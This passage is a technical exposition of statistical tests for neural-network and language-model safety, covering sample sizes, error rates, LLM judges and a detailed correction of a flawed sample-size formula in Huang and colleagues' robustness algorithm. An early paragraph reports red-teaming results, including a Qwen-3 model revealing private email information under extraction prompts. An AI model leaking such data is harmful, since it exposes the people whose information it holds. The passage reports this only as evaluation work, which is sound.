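A chatbot has no natural ball of similar inputs, so the user must specify a distribution of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for this. The user builds a graph of scenarios or questions, and the program samples random parts of it and turns them into independent prompts. To test whole conversations, it samples a path through related questions. Each conversation counts as one sample because its turns depend on each other.

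Chaudhary and colleagues use the number of failures to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range for p based on exact binomial probabilities. A user can pass the model if the whole range is below ε and reject it if the whole range is above ε. Their main results are clear rejections at any sensible ε. Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, had at least a 90% chance of giving unsafe or incorrect answers in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it.

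Language models usually choose their words at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix one prompt and bound the probability of a harmful answer to it. In their example, sampling found no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words, so it belongs in the claim, as the radius does for images. *BEAVER* (2025) also works on single prompts, but it uses no sampling and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer. A prompt is "risky" if this probability is below a chosen threshold. Chaudhary and colleagues combined this method with random prompts, which separates the randomness in the choice of prompt from the randomness in the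 model's answer.

Such tests can easily violate the assumption that cases are independent. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases of translating plain English into a systems-modelling language, and concludes with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. The paper limits this claim to prompts like those in its benchmark and to its own mix of four models. But since 604 is 4 × 151, the cases may be 151 prompts, each given to all four models. If so, the cases are not independent, because a hard prompt could make all four models fail. If each prompt is counted as one case, zero failures in 151 cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 2%.

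The failure test is also less reliable than for images, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment. Human labels are expensive, so many evaluators use another language model as the judge. Suppose the judge flags 90% of real failures and 5% of good answers. A model that never fails still has 5% of its answers flagged, so a test with ε = 0.01 would reject every model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct the limit for this:

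$$\varepsilon' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\varepsilon,$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR the share of good answers it flags. Here ε′ = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0585. The correction is sound but costly. The judge's false alarms add noise, so the running example would need about 112,000 draws instead of 11,000, even if the user knew both rates exactly.

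In practice, the user has to estimate the two rates from human labels. With 100 labels, the estimate of a 5% false-alarm rate is typically off by about two percentage points, while the corrected indifference zone is less than half a point wide. Feng and colleagues widen the safety margin to allow for this estimation error and derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. For a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% and ε = 0.01, a judge that catches 90% of failures is better than a test on the human labels alone only if it flags fewer than about 0.2% of good answers. Their simulations use ε = 0.25, where the condition is much easier to meet.

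Feng and colleagues' bound on the false pass rate is also approximate. It equals the level the user sets plus a remainder that shrinks with more labels and more real failures among the human-labelled answers. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 human-labelled answers include about one real failure, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be poor when failures are rare.

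## Setting the error bounds and computing the sample size

The simplest test fixes the number of draws in advance. The user draws N random inputs from the region, counts the failures K, and passes the region if K is at most a cut-off k. In the running example (ε = 0.01, ε₀ = 0.005, α = β = 0.001), the smallest test that keeps both error rates within their limits has N = 11,036 and k = 79.

How often a region passes this test depends on its adversarial proportion:

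| p | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.6% | 94.6% |
| 0.7% | 60.8% |
| 0.8% | 17.4% |
| 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 1.0% | 0.1% |

The two guarantees cover only the top and bottom rows and the values beyond them. The values in between form the indifference zone, where the chance of a pass falls steadily from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

Quality inspectors call this procedure acceptance sampling. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) apply it to batches of human-labelled data. They write that the US military first used it to check equipment on delivery. Inspectors call α the producer's risk, because the producer loses when a good batch is rejected, and β the consumer's risk.

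A sampling plan suited to one failure-rate limit can be useless for another. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, gives an example plan that draws 52 items and accepts the batch if at most three are defective. A batch with 12% defective items passes 11.5% of the time, and one with 1% passes 99.8% of the time. With ε = 0.01, that plan would therefore accept nearly every region whose failure rate is at the limit.

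### β fixes the cut-off, α fixes the number of draws

The false pass rate has to hold for every p at or above ε, but it is enough to check p = ε. To see why, give each draw a random number between 0 and 1 and call the draw a failure if the number is below p. Raising p can turn successes into failures but never the reverse, so the failure count can only go up and a pass can only become less likely. Feng and colleagues use the same step for language models. By the same argument, the worst case for a false rejection is p = ε₀. The test therefore has to meet two conditions:

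$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon_0^i(1-\varepsilon_0)^{N-i}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

For a given N, the first step is to find the largest cut-off k that the β condition allows. With 1,000 draws and p = 0.01, the chance of at most one failure is 0.0005 and the chance of at most two is 0.0027, so the cut-off can be no higher than 1. A lower cut-off would also be safe, but it would reject more good regions for no benefit, so k is set to 1.

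With k settled, the only way to reduce false rejections is to draw more inputs. Each row of this table has a false pass rate of at most 0.001:

| Draws N | Cut-off k | Chance of rejecting a region with p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 688 | 0 | 96.8% |
| 2,407 | 10 | 66% |
| 5,098 | 30 | 16% |
| 11,036 | 79 | 0.1% |

None of the four tests passes a bad region more than once in a thousand runs. The extra draws make a test less likely to reject a good region. A false pass is the more serious error because it can put a bad network into service, while a false rejection usually means wasted work, such as retraining a network that was fine. A user limited to 5,000 draws should therefore keep β where it is and accept a higher α. Huang and colleagues also keep β strict, but they reduce the number of draws by placing ε₀ well below ε, which weakens the guarantee for good regions without changing the one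 for bad regions.

### Searching for the smallest exact test

NIST writes the two conditions as equations and notes that they have no direct solution. They usually have no exact solution at all, because N and k must be whole numbers, so the practical task is to find the smallest N that satisfies both inequalities. Klie and colleagues describe a search that dates from 1969:

1. Start with k = 0.
2. Find the largest N at which a region with p = ε₀ still passes with probability at least 1 − α.
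3. Find the smallest N at which a region with p = ε passes with probability at most β.
4. If the N from step 3 is no larger than the N from step 2, use it. Otherwise, add 1 to k and go back to step 2.

In the running example, k = 0 doesn't work. The β condition requires at least 688 draws, but the α condition rules out even one, since a single draw from a region with p = 0.005 fails 0.5% of the time, which is more than α. The gap between the minimum and maximum number of draws narrows as k grows. At k = 78, the β condition requires at least 10,918 draws and the α condition allows at most 10,882. At k = 79, the minimum is 11,036 and the maximum is 11,047, so both conditions can be met and the search stops.

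Klie and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial because their inspectors never check the same item twice and a batch may be small. Draws from a region are independent and may repeat, so the binomial formula is exact here.

### The normal approximation

A one-line formula is useful for planning, even if a computer does the final search. When N is large, the failure count K roughly follows a normal distribution with mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1−p)). With 11,036 draws, a region at the upper limit produces 110.4 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 10.5. A region at the lower limit produces 55.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.4.

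A normal variable falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its mean one time in a thousand. Write z(1−β) for this number, and z(1−α) for the corresponding number on the other side. The cut-off must then be at least z(1−β) standard deviations below the mean for ε and at least z(1−α) above the mean for ε₀. The smallest N is the one at which these two requirements meet:

$$N\varepsilon - z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{N\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} = N\varepsilon_0 + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{N\varepsilon_0(1-\varepsilon_0)}.$$

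Dividing by √N and rearranging gives

$$N = \left(\frac{z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\varepsilon_0(1-\varepsilon_0)}}{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0}\right)^2.$$

NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the same formula for a one-sided test. Huang and colleagues print the formula without the square roots, which makes N much too small. In the running example, the numerator is 3.09 × (0.0995 + 0.0705) = 0.5254. Dividing by 0.005 and squaring gives 11,044 draws.

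That is within 0.1% of the exact answer, partly by luck. The same approximation puts the cut-off at 78.1, which a user would round down to 78. With 11,044 draws and k = 78, the exact false pass rate is 0.00068, which is within the limit of 0.001, but the exact false rejection rate is 0.00147, almost 50% more than the user allowed. This happens because the true distribution of K has a longer tail on the high side than the symmetric bell curve. Raising the cut-off to 79 brings both rates under 0.001. NIST also gives a textbook correction that adds 1/(ε − ε₀) draws, here 200, which is more than this case needs.

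Feng and colleagues justify the normal approximation with the Berry–Esseen inequality, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from a normal one. For 11,036 draws at p = 0.01, it limits the error to about 0.04, which is too loose to be useful when β is 0.001.

*Get Global Guarantees* warns that approximate methods can overestimate robustness, and recommends exact statistics. The approximation in the example above erred in the harmless direction, but a popular shortcut, the Wald interval, does overestimate robustness. It estimates the standard deviation from the observed failure share and passes the region if the share plus 3.09 standard deviations is below ε. With one failure in 500 draws, the upper end is 0.0082, so the region passes. But a region with p = 0.01 produces at most one failure in 500 draws about 4% of the time, forty times the stated rate. With no failures,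 the estimated standard deviation is zero, so a region would pass after only ten draws without a failure. Klie and colleagues strongly discourage using this interval for proportions near 0 or 1.

### Four sample sizes for the same promise

Papers on robustness often replace the binomial formula with an inequality that gives an upper bound on the chance of an error. The resulting test meets the user's error bounds, but it may use many more draws than necessary.

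Hoeffding's inequality states that the failure share p̂ exceeds p by t or more with probability at most

$$e^{-2Nt^2},$$

and the same bound applies to shortfalls. Putting the cut-off halfway between the limits, at 0.0075, makes t = 0.0025 on both sides, and N must be at least ln(1000)/(2 × 0.0025²), or about 552,600.

Baluta and colleagues use two Chernoff bounds in PROVERO, one for each direction:

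$$\Pr(\hat p \ge p+\eta) \le e^{-N\eta^2/(3p)}, \qquad \Pr(\hat p \le p-\eta) \le e^{-N\eta^2/(2p)}.$$

The first can fail when η is much larger than p, a restriction that their lemma omits, but η is only 0.0023 here. Choosing the cut-off so that both bounds equal 0.001 at the same N gives

$$N = \frac{(\sqrt{3\varepsilon_0}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon})^2}{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{0.001} \approx 19{,}240.$$

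The last two columns of this table are the error rates each test would really have, worked out from the binomial distribution.

| Method | Draws | Cut-off | False passes at p = 0.01 | False rejections at p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 552,621 | 4,144 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| Chernoff, as in PROVERO | 19,243 | 140 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |
| Normal approximation | 11,044 | 78 | 0.00068 | 0.00147 |
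| Exact binomial | 11,036 | 79 | 0.00100 | 0.00097 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires fifty times too many draws because it doesn't depend on p. It must hold even at p = 0.5, where a single draw has a variance of 0.25, while at p = 0.01 the variance is only 0.0099. It works well when p is near one half. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives an example with a true probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, where 1,000 draws reduce the bound to about two in a billion. Limits on failure rates are rarely near one half, so Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice here.

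The Chernoff bounds do use p, and they reduce the excess to 74%. Most of the remaining excess comes from their exponential form, which overstates the tail of the distribution, so an error rate of 0.001 seems to require a margin of 3.72 standard deviations instead of 3.09. Even the sharpest Chernoff bound would need about 15,900 draws. The rest of the excess comes from the round constants 3 and 2, which simplify the algebra.

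There is no good reason to use either inequality for a single fixed-size test, since a computer finds the exact answer almost instantly. The inequalities are more useful in algorithms that run many tests and whose proofs need a simple formula.

### The zero-failure test

The cheapest safe test has a cut-off of 0, so a single failure rejects the region. A region with p = ε survives N draws with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, and setting this to at most β gives

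$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} = \frac{-6.908}{-0.01005} = 687.3,$$

so 688 clean draws are enough. Engineers use the same rule for hardware. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide for quality staff, tells readers that if 300 units all pass on a vibration table, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. (The exact number is 299.)

The zero-failure test uses one-sixteenth of the draws and gives the same protection against false passes, but it rejects most of the regions a user would accept. It rejects a region with p = 0.005 about 97% of the time and a region with p = 0.001, a tenth of the limit, about half the time. A region would need a p below about 1.5 in a million to pass 99.9% of the time. The test is therefore sensible only when the user expects practically no failures, or as a quick first check.

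Users may also be tempted to rerun a failed test with new samples until it passes. For a region with p = 0.01, each run has about a one in a thousand chance of passing, but the chance of at least one pass in 100 runs is about 9%. The guarantee covers only a single run with settings chosen in advance, so it also doesn't hold if the user raises k from 79 to 85 after counting 83 failures.

### What each setting costs

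Every row of this table changes the running example in one respect and uses the normal approximation.

| Change | Draws | Compared with 11,044 |
|---|---|---|
| ε₀ lowered to 0.0025 | 3,800 | 0.34 times |
| α relaxed to 0.05 | 7,200 | 0.65 times |
| α tightened to 10⁻⁶ | 16,500 | 1.5 times |
| β tightened to 10⁻⁶ | 19,100 | 1.7 times |
| α and β both tightened to 10⁻⁶ | 26,100 | 2.4 times |
| ε₀ raised to 0.0075 | 52,700 | 4.8 times |
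| ε and ε₀ both divided by 10 | 111,200 | 10 times |

Reducing both error rates a thousandfold takes only 2.4 times as many draws, because the tails of the normal distribution fall off so quickly that z just has to rise from 3.09 to 4.75. When Huang and colleagues timed their tool on RegNetX, an image network, running time likewise rose only slowly as they reduced α or β towards one in a million. Tightening β takes slightly more draws than tightening α because the failure count varies more at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.005.

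Halving the gap ε − ε₀ quadruples N if nothing else changes. In the table the factor is 4.8, because raising ε₀ to 0.0075 also increases the variance. As the gap shrinks further, the factor approaches four. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, a survey of sampling tests for systems with random behaviour, describe the sample size of a fixed-size test as linear in the indifference region. This does not match the formula, but it is closer to correct for the zero-failure test (ε₀ = 0), which needs about 6.9/ε draws at β = 0.001, so halving ε doubles the number of draws.

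ε₀, the least obvious of the four settings, therefore deserves the most thought. It is a guess about how good the region is, whereas ε usually comes from an outside requirement, and α and β can be made small with few extra draws. If the user expects a p of around 0.002, then ε₀ = 0.0025 is a reasonable choice, and the test needs a third of the draws. If the true p turns out to be 0.006, the test will probably make the disappointing but not dangerous error of rejecting a region that meets the limit.

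Some users fix N first instead. Voráček notes that this is standard in randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote of a network's labels over many noisy copies of an input. Practitioners there allow a 0.001 chance of wrongly claiming robustness, draw 100,000 copies, and accept whatever chance of the opposite error results. (Voráček calls the first of these rates α, whereas Huang and colleagues use α for the rate of false rejections, so the meaning of α depends on the paper.) With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, 100,000 draws would reliably pass regions with p up to about 0.0081. For a region with p = 0.005, almost nine tenths of those draws would be unnecessary. Voráček considers it more relevant in practice to set both error rates and let them determine the number of draws.

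Legay and Delahaye mention that fixing N in advance makes the work easy to divide among processors, because each processor's share is set from the start. The main drawback, which sequential tests avoid, is that an obviously good or bad region takes almost as much computation as a borderline one.

### Getting ε from a failure-rate requirement

Huang and colleagues say that ε can come from the safety requirements, and Baluta and colleagues cite proposals for road-safety standards to limit how often a self-driving car's perception system fails. Such a requirement is seldom stated per random draw, so the user has to convert it to that form.

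Suppose a camera records 108,000 frames an hour and the requirement allows ten of them to be misread. If every frame were a random draw from the tested region, ε would be 10/108,000, or about 0.00009. With ε₀ at half of ε and the usual error rates, the test would need about 1.2 million draws. If the region instead describes raindrops on the lens, and rain affects 5% of frames, only 5,400 frames an hour are draws from the region. This raises ε to 10/5,400, or about 0.0019, and the test needs only about 60,000 draws.

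This second calculation assigns all ten allowed errors to rain. If the network also misreads some dry frames, the user has to divide the ten errors between the two conditions. Reserving five for dry weather halves the ε for rain and doubles the number of draws. If the requirement is about accidents, the user also needs to know how often a misread frame leads to an accident, which no robustness test can measure.

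The conversion depends on how often each condition occurs in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, sold with a promise of 90% accuracy in Germany. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%. Another who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86% and concludes that the promise is broken. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the network's true accuracy there is 90.7%. In the terms used here, the tolerated proportion is 10% and p is 6%, 14% or 9.3%, depending on the mixture. Larger samples wouldn't reconcile the two testers' results, because each tester correctly measured accuracy for a different mixture of cats and dogs.

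To address this, Wiesbrock models the conditions of use with explicit probabilities and draws the tests from that model. These probabilities may be wrong, and α and β do not cover that error. If rain affects 10% of frames instead of the modeled 5%, a network that only just meets the limit will make 20 errors an hour in the rain, regardless of N.

### How likely is it that a pass is wrong?

Setting β = 0.001 means that a bad region has at most a 0.1% chance of passing, not that a region that passes has a 0.1% chance of being bad. Klie and colleagues make a mistake of this kind when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level "with a chance of β". With β = 0.001, this would mean that accepted batches are almost never good. They probably meant 1 − β, but that would also be wrong, because β is the chance that a bad batch is accepted.

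The chance that a pass is wrong also depends on how many of the tested regions are bad. If a share π of them has p = ε and the rest have p = ε₀, and the test's error rates are exactly β and α, then Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For the same test, the share of passes that are wrong depends on how many of the tested regions are bad. Suppose a test gives the wrong result for 0.1% of bad regions and 0.1% of good ones, and a user runs it on 10,000 regions. If half are bad, about 5 bad regions and 4,995 good ones pass, so 0.1% of the passes are wrong, which matches the test's error rate. If 99% are bad, about 10 bad regions and 100 good ones pass, and 9% of the passes are wrong. If all but ten are bad, about half of the passes are wrong.

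A higher false rejection rate makes a test's passes less trustworthy, even when its β is no worse. With the same even split as before, the zero-failure test also passes about 5 of the 5,000 bad regions, but it passes only about 159 of the good ones, so 3% of its passes are wrong instead of 0.1%.

These figures are calculated with every bad region exactly at the limit, where a false pass is most likely. A region with p = 0.012 passes the 11,036-draw test only about three times in ten million. If p is clearly above the limit in most bad regions, false passes will be much rarer than the formula suggests. But a user who doesn't know how p varies from region to region cannot calculate the probability that any single pass is wrong. Voráček remarks that confidence intervals, which rest on the same kind of guarantee, give no assurance about an individual result after it has been obtained.

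## The ε-robustness algorithm of Huang et al. and its faulty sample size

Huang and colleagues call their decision procedure Algorithm 1 and its implementation EWRD. The algorithm is a fixed-size test that stops early if the remaining draws can no longer change the answer. The design is sound, but the 2021 paper uses a wrong formula to compute both the number of draws and the cut-off. In the running example, the algorithm therefore draws 891 inputs instead of about 11,000, and it passes a region with p = 0.01 a third of the time instead of once in a thousand.

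### Algorithm 1 step by step

The user supplies the network F, the input x\*, the radius r and its norm, the tolerated proportion ε, and the two error rates α and β. The algorithm first builds the failure test from the set of acceptable labels. It then looks up the number of standard deviations that corresponds to each error rate, which is 3.09 for a rate of 0.001.

The user does not supply the lower limit ε₀. By default the algorithm sets

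$$\varepsilon_0 = \varepsilon - \min\big(\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon),\ 0.005\big).$$

For ε = 0.01 this gives ε₀ = 0.005, the value in the running example. The gap between ε₀ and ε stays at 0.005 for every larger ε, which is a poor default. At ε = 0.2, a correct test needs about 242,000 draws to tell 20% from 19.5%, but would need only about 470 with ε₀ = 0.1. Below ε = 0.005 the formula reduces to ε₀ = ε², so at ε = 0.001 the algorithm is guaranteed to pass a region only if at most one input in a million is bad. Huang and colleagues let the user choose any other ε₀ between 0 and ε.

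Next come the number of draws and the share c of correct labels needed for a pass, as the paper prints them:

$$N = \left\lceil \max\left\{\left(\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,z_{1-\beta} - \varepsilon_0(1-\varepsilon_0)\,z_{\alpha}}{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0}\right)^2,\ \frac{9(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right\rceil, \qquad c = (1-\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,z_{1-\beta}}{\sqrt N}.$$

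Here z(α) is −3.09, so the minus sign adds the two terms. The second entry in the maximum does not depend on the error rates. It is a floor that keeps the normal approximation usable by requiring the expected number of failures at p = ε to be at least three standard deviations above zero.

The algorithm then draws inputs one at a time and counts the correct labels. It returns SAT (pass) once the count reaches cN, and UNSAT (reject) once it no longer can.

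### Early stopping helps with rejections only

Stopping the test once its outcome is settled leaves both error rates unchanged, because the full run would have given the same answer. The work saved depends on the outcome. The correct test for the running example has 11,036 draws and allows 79 failures, so it can reject at the 80th failure but can pass only after 10,957 correct labels.

| p | Usual verdict | Average number of draws |
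|---|---|---|
| 50% | reject | 160 |
| 10% | reject | 800 |
| 2% | reject | 4,000 |
| 0.5% | pass | 11,012 |
| 0 | pass | 10,957 |

Even a perfect region reduces the number of draws by only 79, or 0.7%. Anyone testing a good network, where most regions pass, should therefore plan for the full number of draws every time.

When a run is rejected at its 80th failure, on draw n, the observed failure rate 80/n also slightly overestimates p on average, because a rejected run always ends on a failure. An unbiased estimate is 79/(n − 1).

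### The missing square root

The variance of a single draw is p(1−p), and its standard deviation is the square root of that. The paper's derivation includes the square root in one equation but drops it in the next, and Algorithm 1 uses the second version. At p = 0.01 the variance is 0.0099 and the standard deviation is 0.0995, so the algorithm uses a standard deviation about ten times too small.

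This affects both the sample size and the cut-off. The part of the sample-size formula that depends on the error rates gives 85 draws instead of the correct 11,044, and the formula's minimum then raises this to 891. The cut-off should be 3.09 standard deviations below the expected number of failures at p = ε, but the printed formula puts it only 0.31 below. With 891 draws, the expected number is 8.91, and the algorithm passes any region with seven or fewer failures.

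The user asked for both error rates to be 0.1%, but the binomial formula gives much higher rates for this test. A region with p = 0.01 passes 33% of the time, and a region with p = 0.005 fails 8% of the time.

Worse, the user cannot fix this by choosing a smaller β. Lowering β from one in a thousand to one in a million leaves the test unchanged, with 891 draws and seven allowed failures. At ε = 0.01, the error bounds have almost no effect, although the paper describes them as controllable by the user.

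The table shows what the printed formulas give for the four values of ε at which Huang and colleagues timed their tool, with α = β = 0.001 and the default ε₀.

| ε | Draws prescribed | Failures allowed | Real false pass rate at p = ε | Draws a correct test needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8,991 | 8 | 46% | 9,230 |
| 0.01 | 891 | 7 | 33% | 11,036 |
| 0.1 | 11,829 | 1,152 | 18% | about 134,000 |
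| 0.2 | 38,379 | 7,578 | 11% | about 242,000 |

The top row is a surprise. At ε = 0.001 the number of draws is nearly right, thanks to the floor, and almost all of the damage comes from the cut-off. A correct test with 9,230 draws allows one failure, not eight. (It would also reject a region with p = 0.0005 about 94% of the time, because the default ε₀ is so low.)

Repairing the algorithm requires correcting both the sample-size formula and the cut-off formula. With the right number of draws but the old cut-off, a region with p = 0.01 still passes about 39% of the time. With the right cut-off formula but only 891 draws, a pass would require 891.3 correct labels out of 891, so the algorithm would reject every region after a single draw.

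### Did the program have the same fault?

The published running times suggest that the error was in the code as well as the paper. A decision on ResNet18 took 3.34, 0.30, 4.05 and 12.89 seconds at ε = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. Dividing these times by the numbers of draws in the table gives 0.37, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.34 milliseconds per draw, which is close to constant.

The clearest evidence is the drop in running time between ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. The algorithm ran roughly ten times faster at ε = 0.01 on all nine networks that Huang and colleagues timed, and the faulty formula predicts a factor of 10.1. With the square roots included, the two settings need about the same number of draws, so the times should hardly have differed. Huang and colleagues note that the running time first falls and then rises as ε increases, and that this agrees with the formula in Algorithm 1.

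It is unclear whether Huang et al. later corrected the fault. The abstract of the 2022 conference version contains no formula, and in a footnote to the 2021 paper they only promise a link to the tools after review. *Word Level Robustness Enhancement* (2022), by Huang, Yang and colleagues, does link to code, but that code implements a defence for text classifiers, which takes a vote over many random rewordings of a sentence.

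The same group's work on text uses sound bounds. The voting defence relies on a valid exponential inequality, under which a little over 207 rewordings are enough for an error rate of 10⁻⁵ when the classifier is right on more than two thirds of them. Yang and colleagues, who finished their paper two months after the ε-robustness one, use Hoeffding's inequality. So the missing root looks like a slip in one derivation. The error still matters because anyone who implements the algorithm from the 2021 text will copy it, and because *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists ε-weakened robustness among the methods of statistical verification.

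### What a pass from the faulty test is worth

The results are still useful, because allowing at most seven failures in 891 draws is a valid test of a looser limit. A region with p = 0.022 passes it with probability at most 0.001. Huang and colleagues fixed the number of draws and the cut-off before sampling, so we can read every pass they report at ε = 0.01 as a pass at ε = 0.022 with the promised β.

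The same calculation turns their ε = 0.001 into 0.0024, their 0.1 into 0.106 and their 0.2 into 0.204. The correction more than doubles the smallest ε but barely changes the other two, because for those the algorithm draws enough samples to estimate p closely even though the cut-off is in the wrong place.

False rejections need a similar adjustment. With 891 draws, the test reliably passes only regions with p up to about 0.22%. Its actual indifference zone therefore runs from 0.22% to 2.2%, a factor of ten, although the user asked for a factor of two.

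### The comparison with ERAN

On the small CIFAR-10 network (four layers, 7,154 neurons), ERAN could rarely prove a radius of 2 safe, while the sampling test passed inputs at radius 18.49. After the correction, those passes support p < 0.0024 instead of p < 0.001, which hardly changes the contrast between the two methods.

Huang and colleagues also compared the running times of EWRD and ERAN on six networks. All times are in seconds.

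| Network | EWRD, ε = 0.0001 | EWRD, ε = 0.001 | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 4.80 | 0.38 | 26.90 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | 2.68 | 0.55 | 3.03 |
| ConvSuper, MNIST | 5.16 | 0.63 | 32.04 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 5.87 | 0.51 | 529.89 |
| ConvBig, CIFAR-10 | 5.03 | 0.51 | 94.83 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 40.07 | 3.34 | 2,971.37 |

Correcting the sample size would leave these times almost unchanged. At ε = 0.0001, Algorithm 1 prescribes 89,991 draws, while a correct test with the same ε₀ would need 69,075 if it allowed no failures.

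Huang and colleagues say they give the times only for reference, but they justify their choice of ε by arguing that the two problems are very close when ε is very small. They are not close at 0.0001, because a region of radius 2 around a handwritten digit contains about 10⁵⁴⁸ images, so p can be below 0.0001 while 10⁵⁴³ of them are bad. The table shows that sampling solves an easier problem quickly. A comparison on the same problem requires verifiers that bound a probability. *BaB-prob* makes such a comparison, testing its method against PROVEN and two other such verifiers under Gaussian noise.

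The method is also still fast with the correct sample size, though slower than reported. At ε = 0.01, the correct test needs 12 times as many draws. On the 2018 graphics card that Huang and colleagues used, this would raise the time for a decision from 0.30 to about 3.7 seconds on ResNet18 and from 4.86 seconds to about a minute on VGG19.

### Robustness curves on CIFAR-10

A robustness curve gives, for each radius, the percentage of test images whose region passes. Huang and colleagues drew such curves for four larger networks (ResNet18, RegNetX, DenseNet121 and DPN92) under ℓ∞ noise. For ResNet18, more than 90% of the regions passed at radius 12.75 with ε = 0.01, but only 25% passed at radius 76.5, even with ε = 0.2.

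The second figure is more reliable. With 38,379 draws, a pass is strong evidence that p is below 20.4% and a rejection is strong evidence that it is above 19.1%, so few regions can be misclassified. The figure for radius 12.75 needs a new label, since those passes support a limit of 2.2%.

The curves for ε = 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 nearly coincide because the misclassified share rises sharply beyond a certain radius. This steepness also limits how much the fault can distort a radius. For the car photograph in the multi-label experiment, the search tool EWRE found a largest passing radius of 29.59 at ε = 0.01 and 33.06 at ε = 0.05. A fivefold increase in ε raised the radius by 12%, so confusing 1% with 2.2% should change it by less. This is only a rough check, because both radii come from the faulty test, but it suggests that the published radii are reasonable estimates, though the 0.1% error rate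 no longer holds for them.

One published average looks wrong for a different reason. For DenseNet121, the mean passing radius falls from 64.31 at ε = 0.15 to 61.75 at ε = 0.2. Allowing more failures cannot reduce the largest passing radius on the same images, and sampling error at these values of ε is far too small to explain the drop. Either the two averages come from different images or one of them is a mistake.

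### Five digit networks with similar accuracy

The most interesting experiment tests whether ε-robustness can reveal defects that test accuracy does not. Huang and colleagues trained a baseline network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and four variants, each with one deliberate flaw or omission. They searched for the largest ℓ2 radius that passed at ε = 0.02 on 1,000 test images, 100 per digit.

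| Network | Difference from the baseline | Accuracy | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-Base | none | 98.97% | 2,748 |
| Conv-NoPooling | no max-pooling layers | 99.03% | 2,040 |
| Conv-Overfit | trained until the training error was near zero | 98.88% | 1,734 |
| Conv-NoNorm | no normalization | 98.41% | 1,068 |

The network without pooling has the best accuracy in the table, and its mean radius is a quarter smaller than the baseline's. A radius of 2,748 spread over 784 pixels is a typical change of about 98 grey levels per pixel, which is heavy noise. The published samplers do not clip it.

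The fifth network, Conv-Imbalance, was trained on data with 90% of the 5s removed. It reached 98.66% accuracy on a test set that also lacked most of the 5s. Images of 5s had the lowest mean radius of any digit.

At ε = 0.02, the faulty formula gives 452 draws and allows seven failures, so a pass supports an upper limit of only 4.3% on the failure probability. This does not change the ranking of the networks, since the same cut-off applies to all of them and the smallest gap between two networks in the table is about 300. By comparison, the baseline's radii have a standard deviation of about 790 across images, which gives the mean over 1,000 images a standard error of about 25.

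A bigger weakness is that Huang and colleagues trained only one network of each kind. The 1,000 images are enough to show that these particular networks differ, but not that removing the pooling layers caused the difference, because two baseline networks trained from different random starting weights might also have different mean radii. Three or four training runs per variant would have settled this, and would have taken little compute on networks this small.

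### Regions around misclassified images

Huang and colleagues also ran EWRD around images that the networks misclassify, where worst-case robustness is impossible. For each of the four CIFAR-10 networks, they averaged the passing radius over correctly classified images, then tested every misclassified test image at that average radius.

| Network | Radius at ε = 0.01 | Passed at ε = 0.01 | Passed at ε = 0.2 |
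|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.47 | 2.78% | 6.71% |
| RegNetX | 52.86 | 4.18% | 8.43% |
| DenseNet121 | 41.17 | 2.76% | 5.33% |
| DPN92 | 34.44 | 1.29% | 8.05% |

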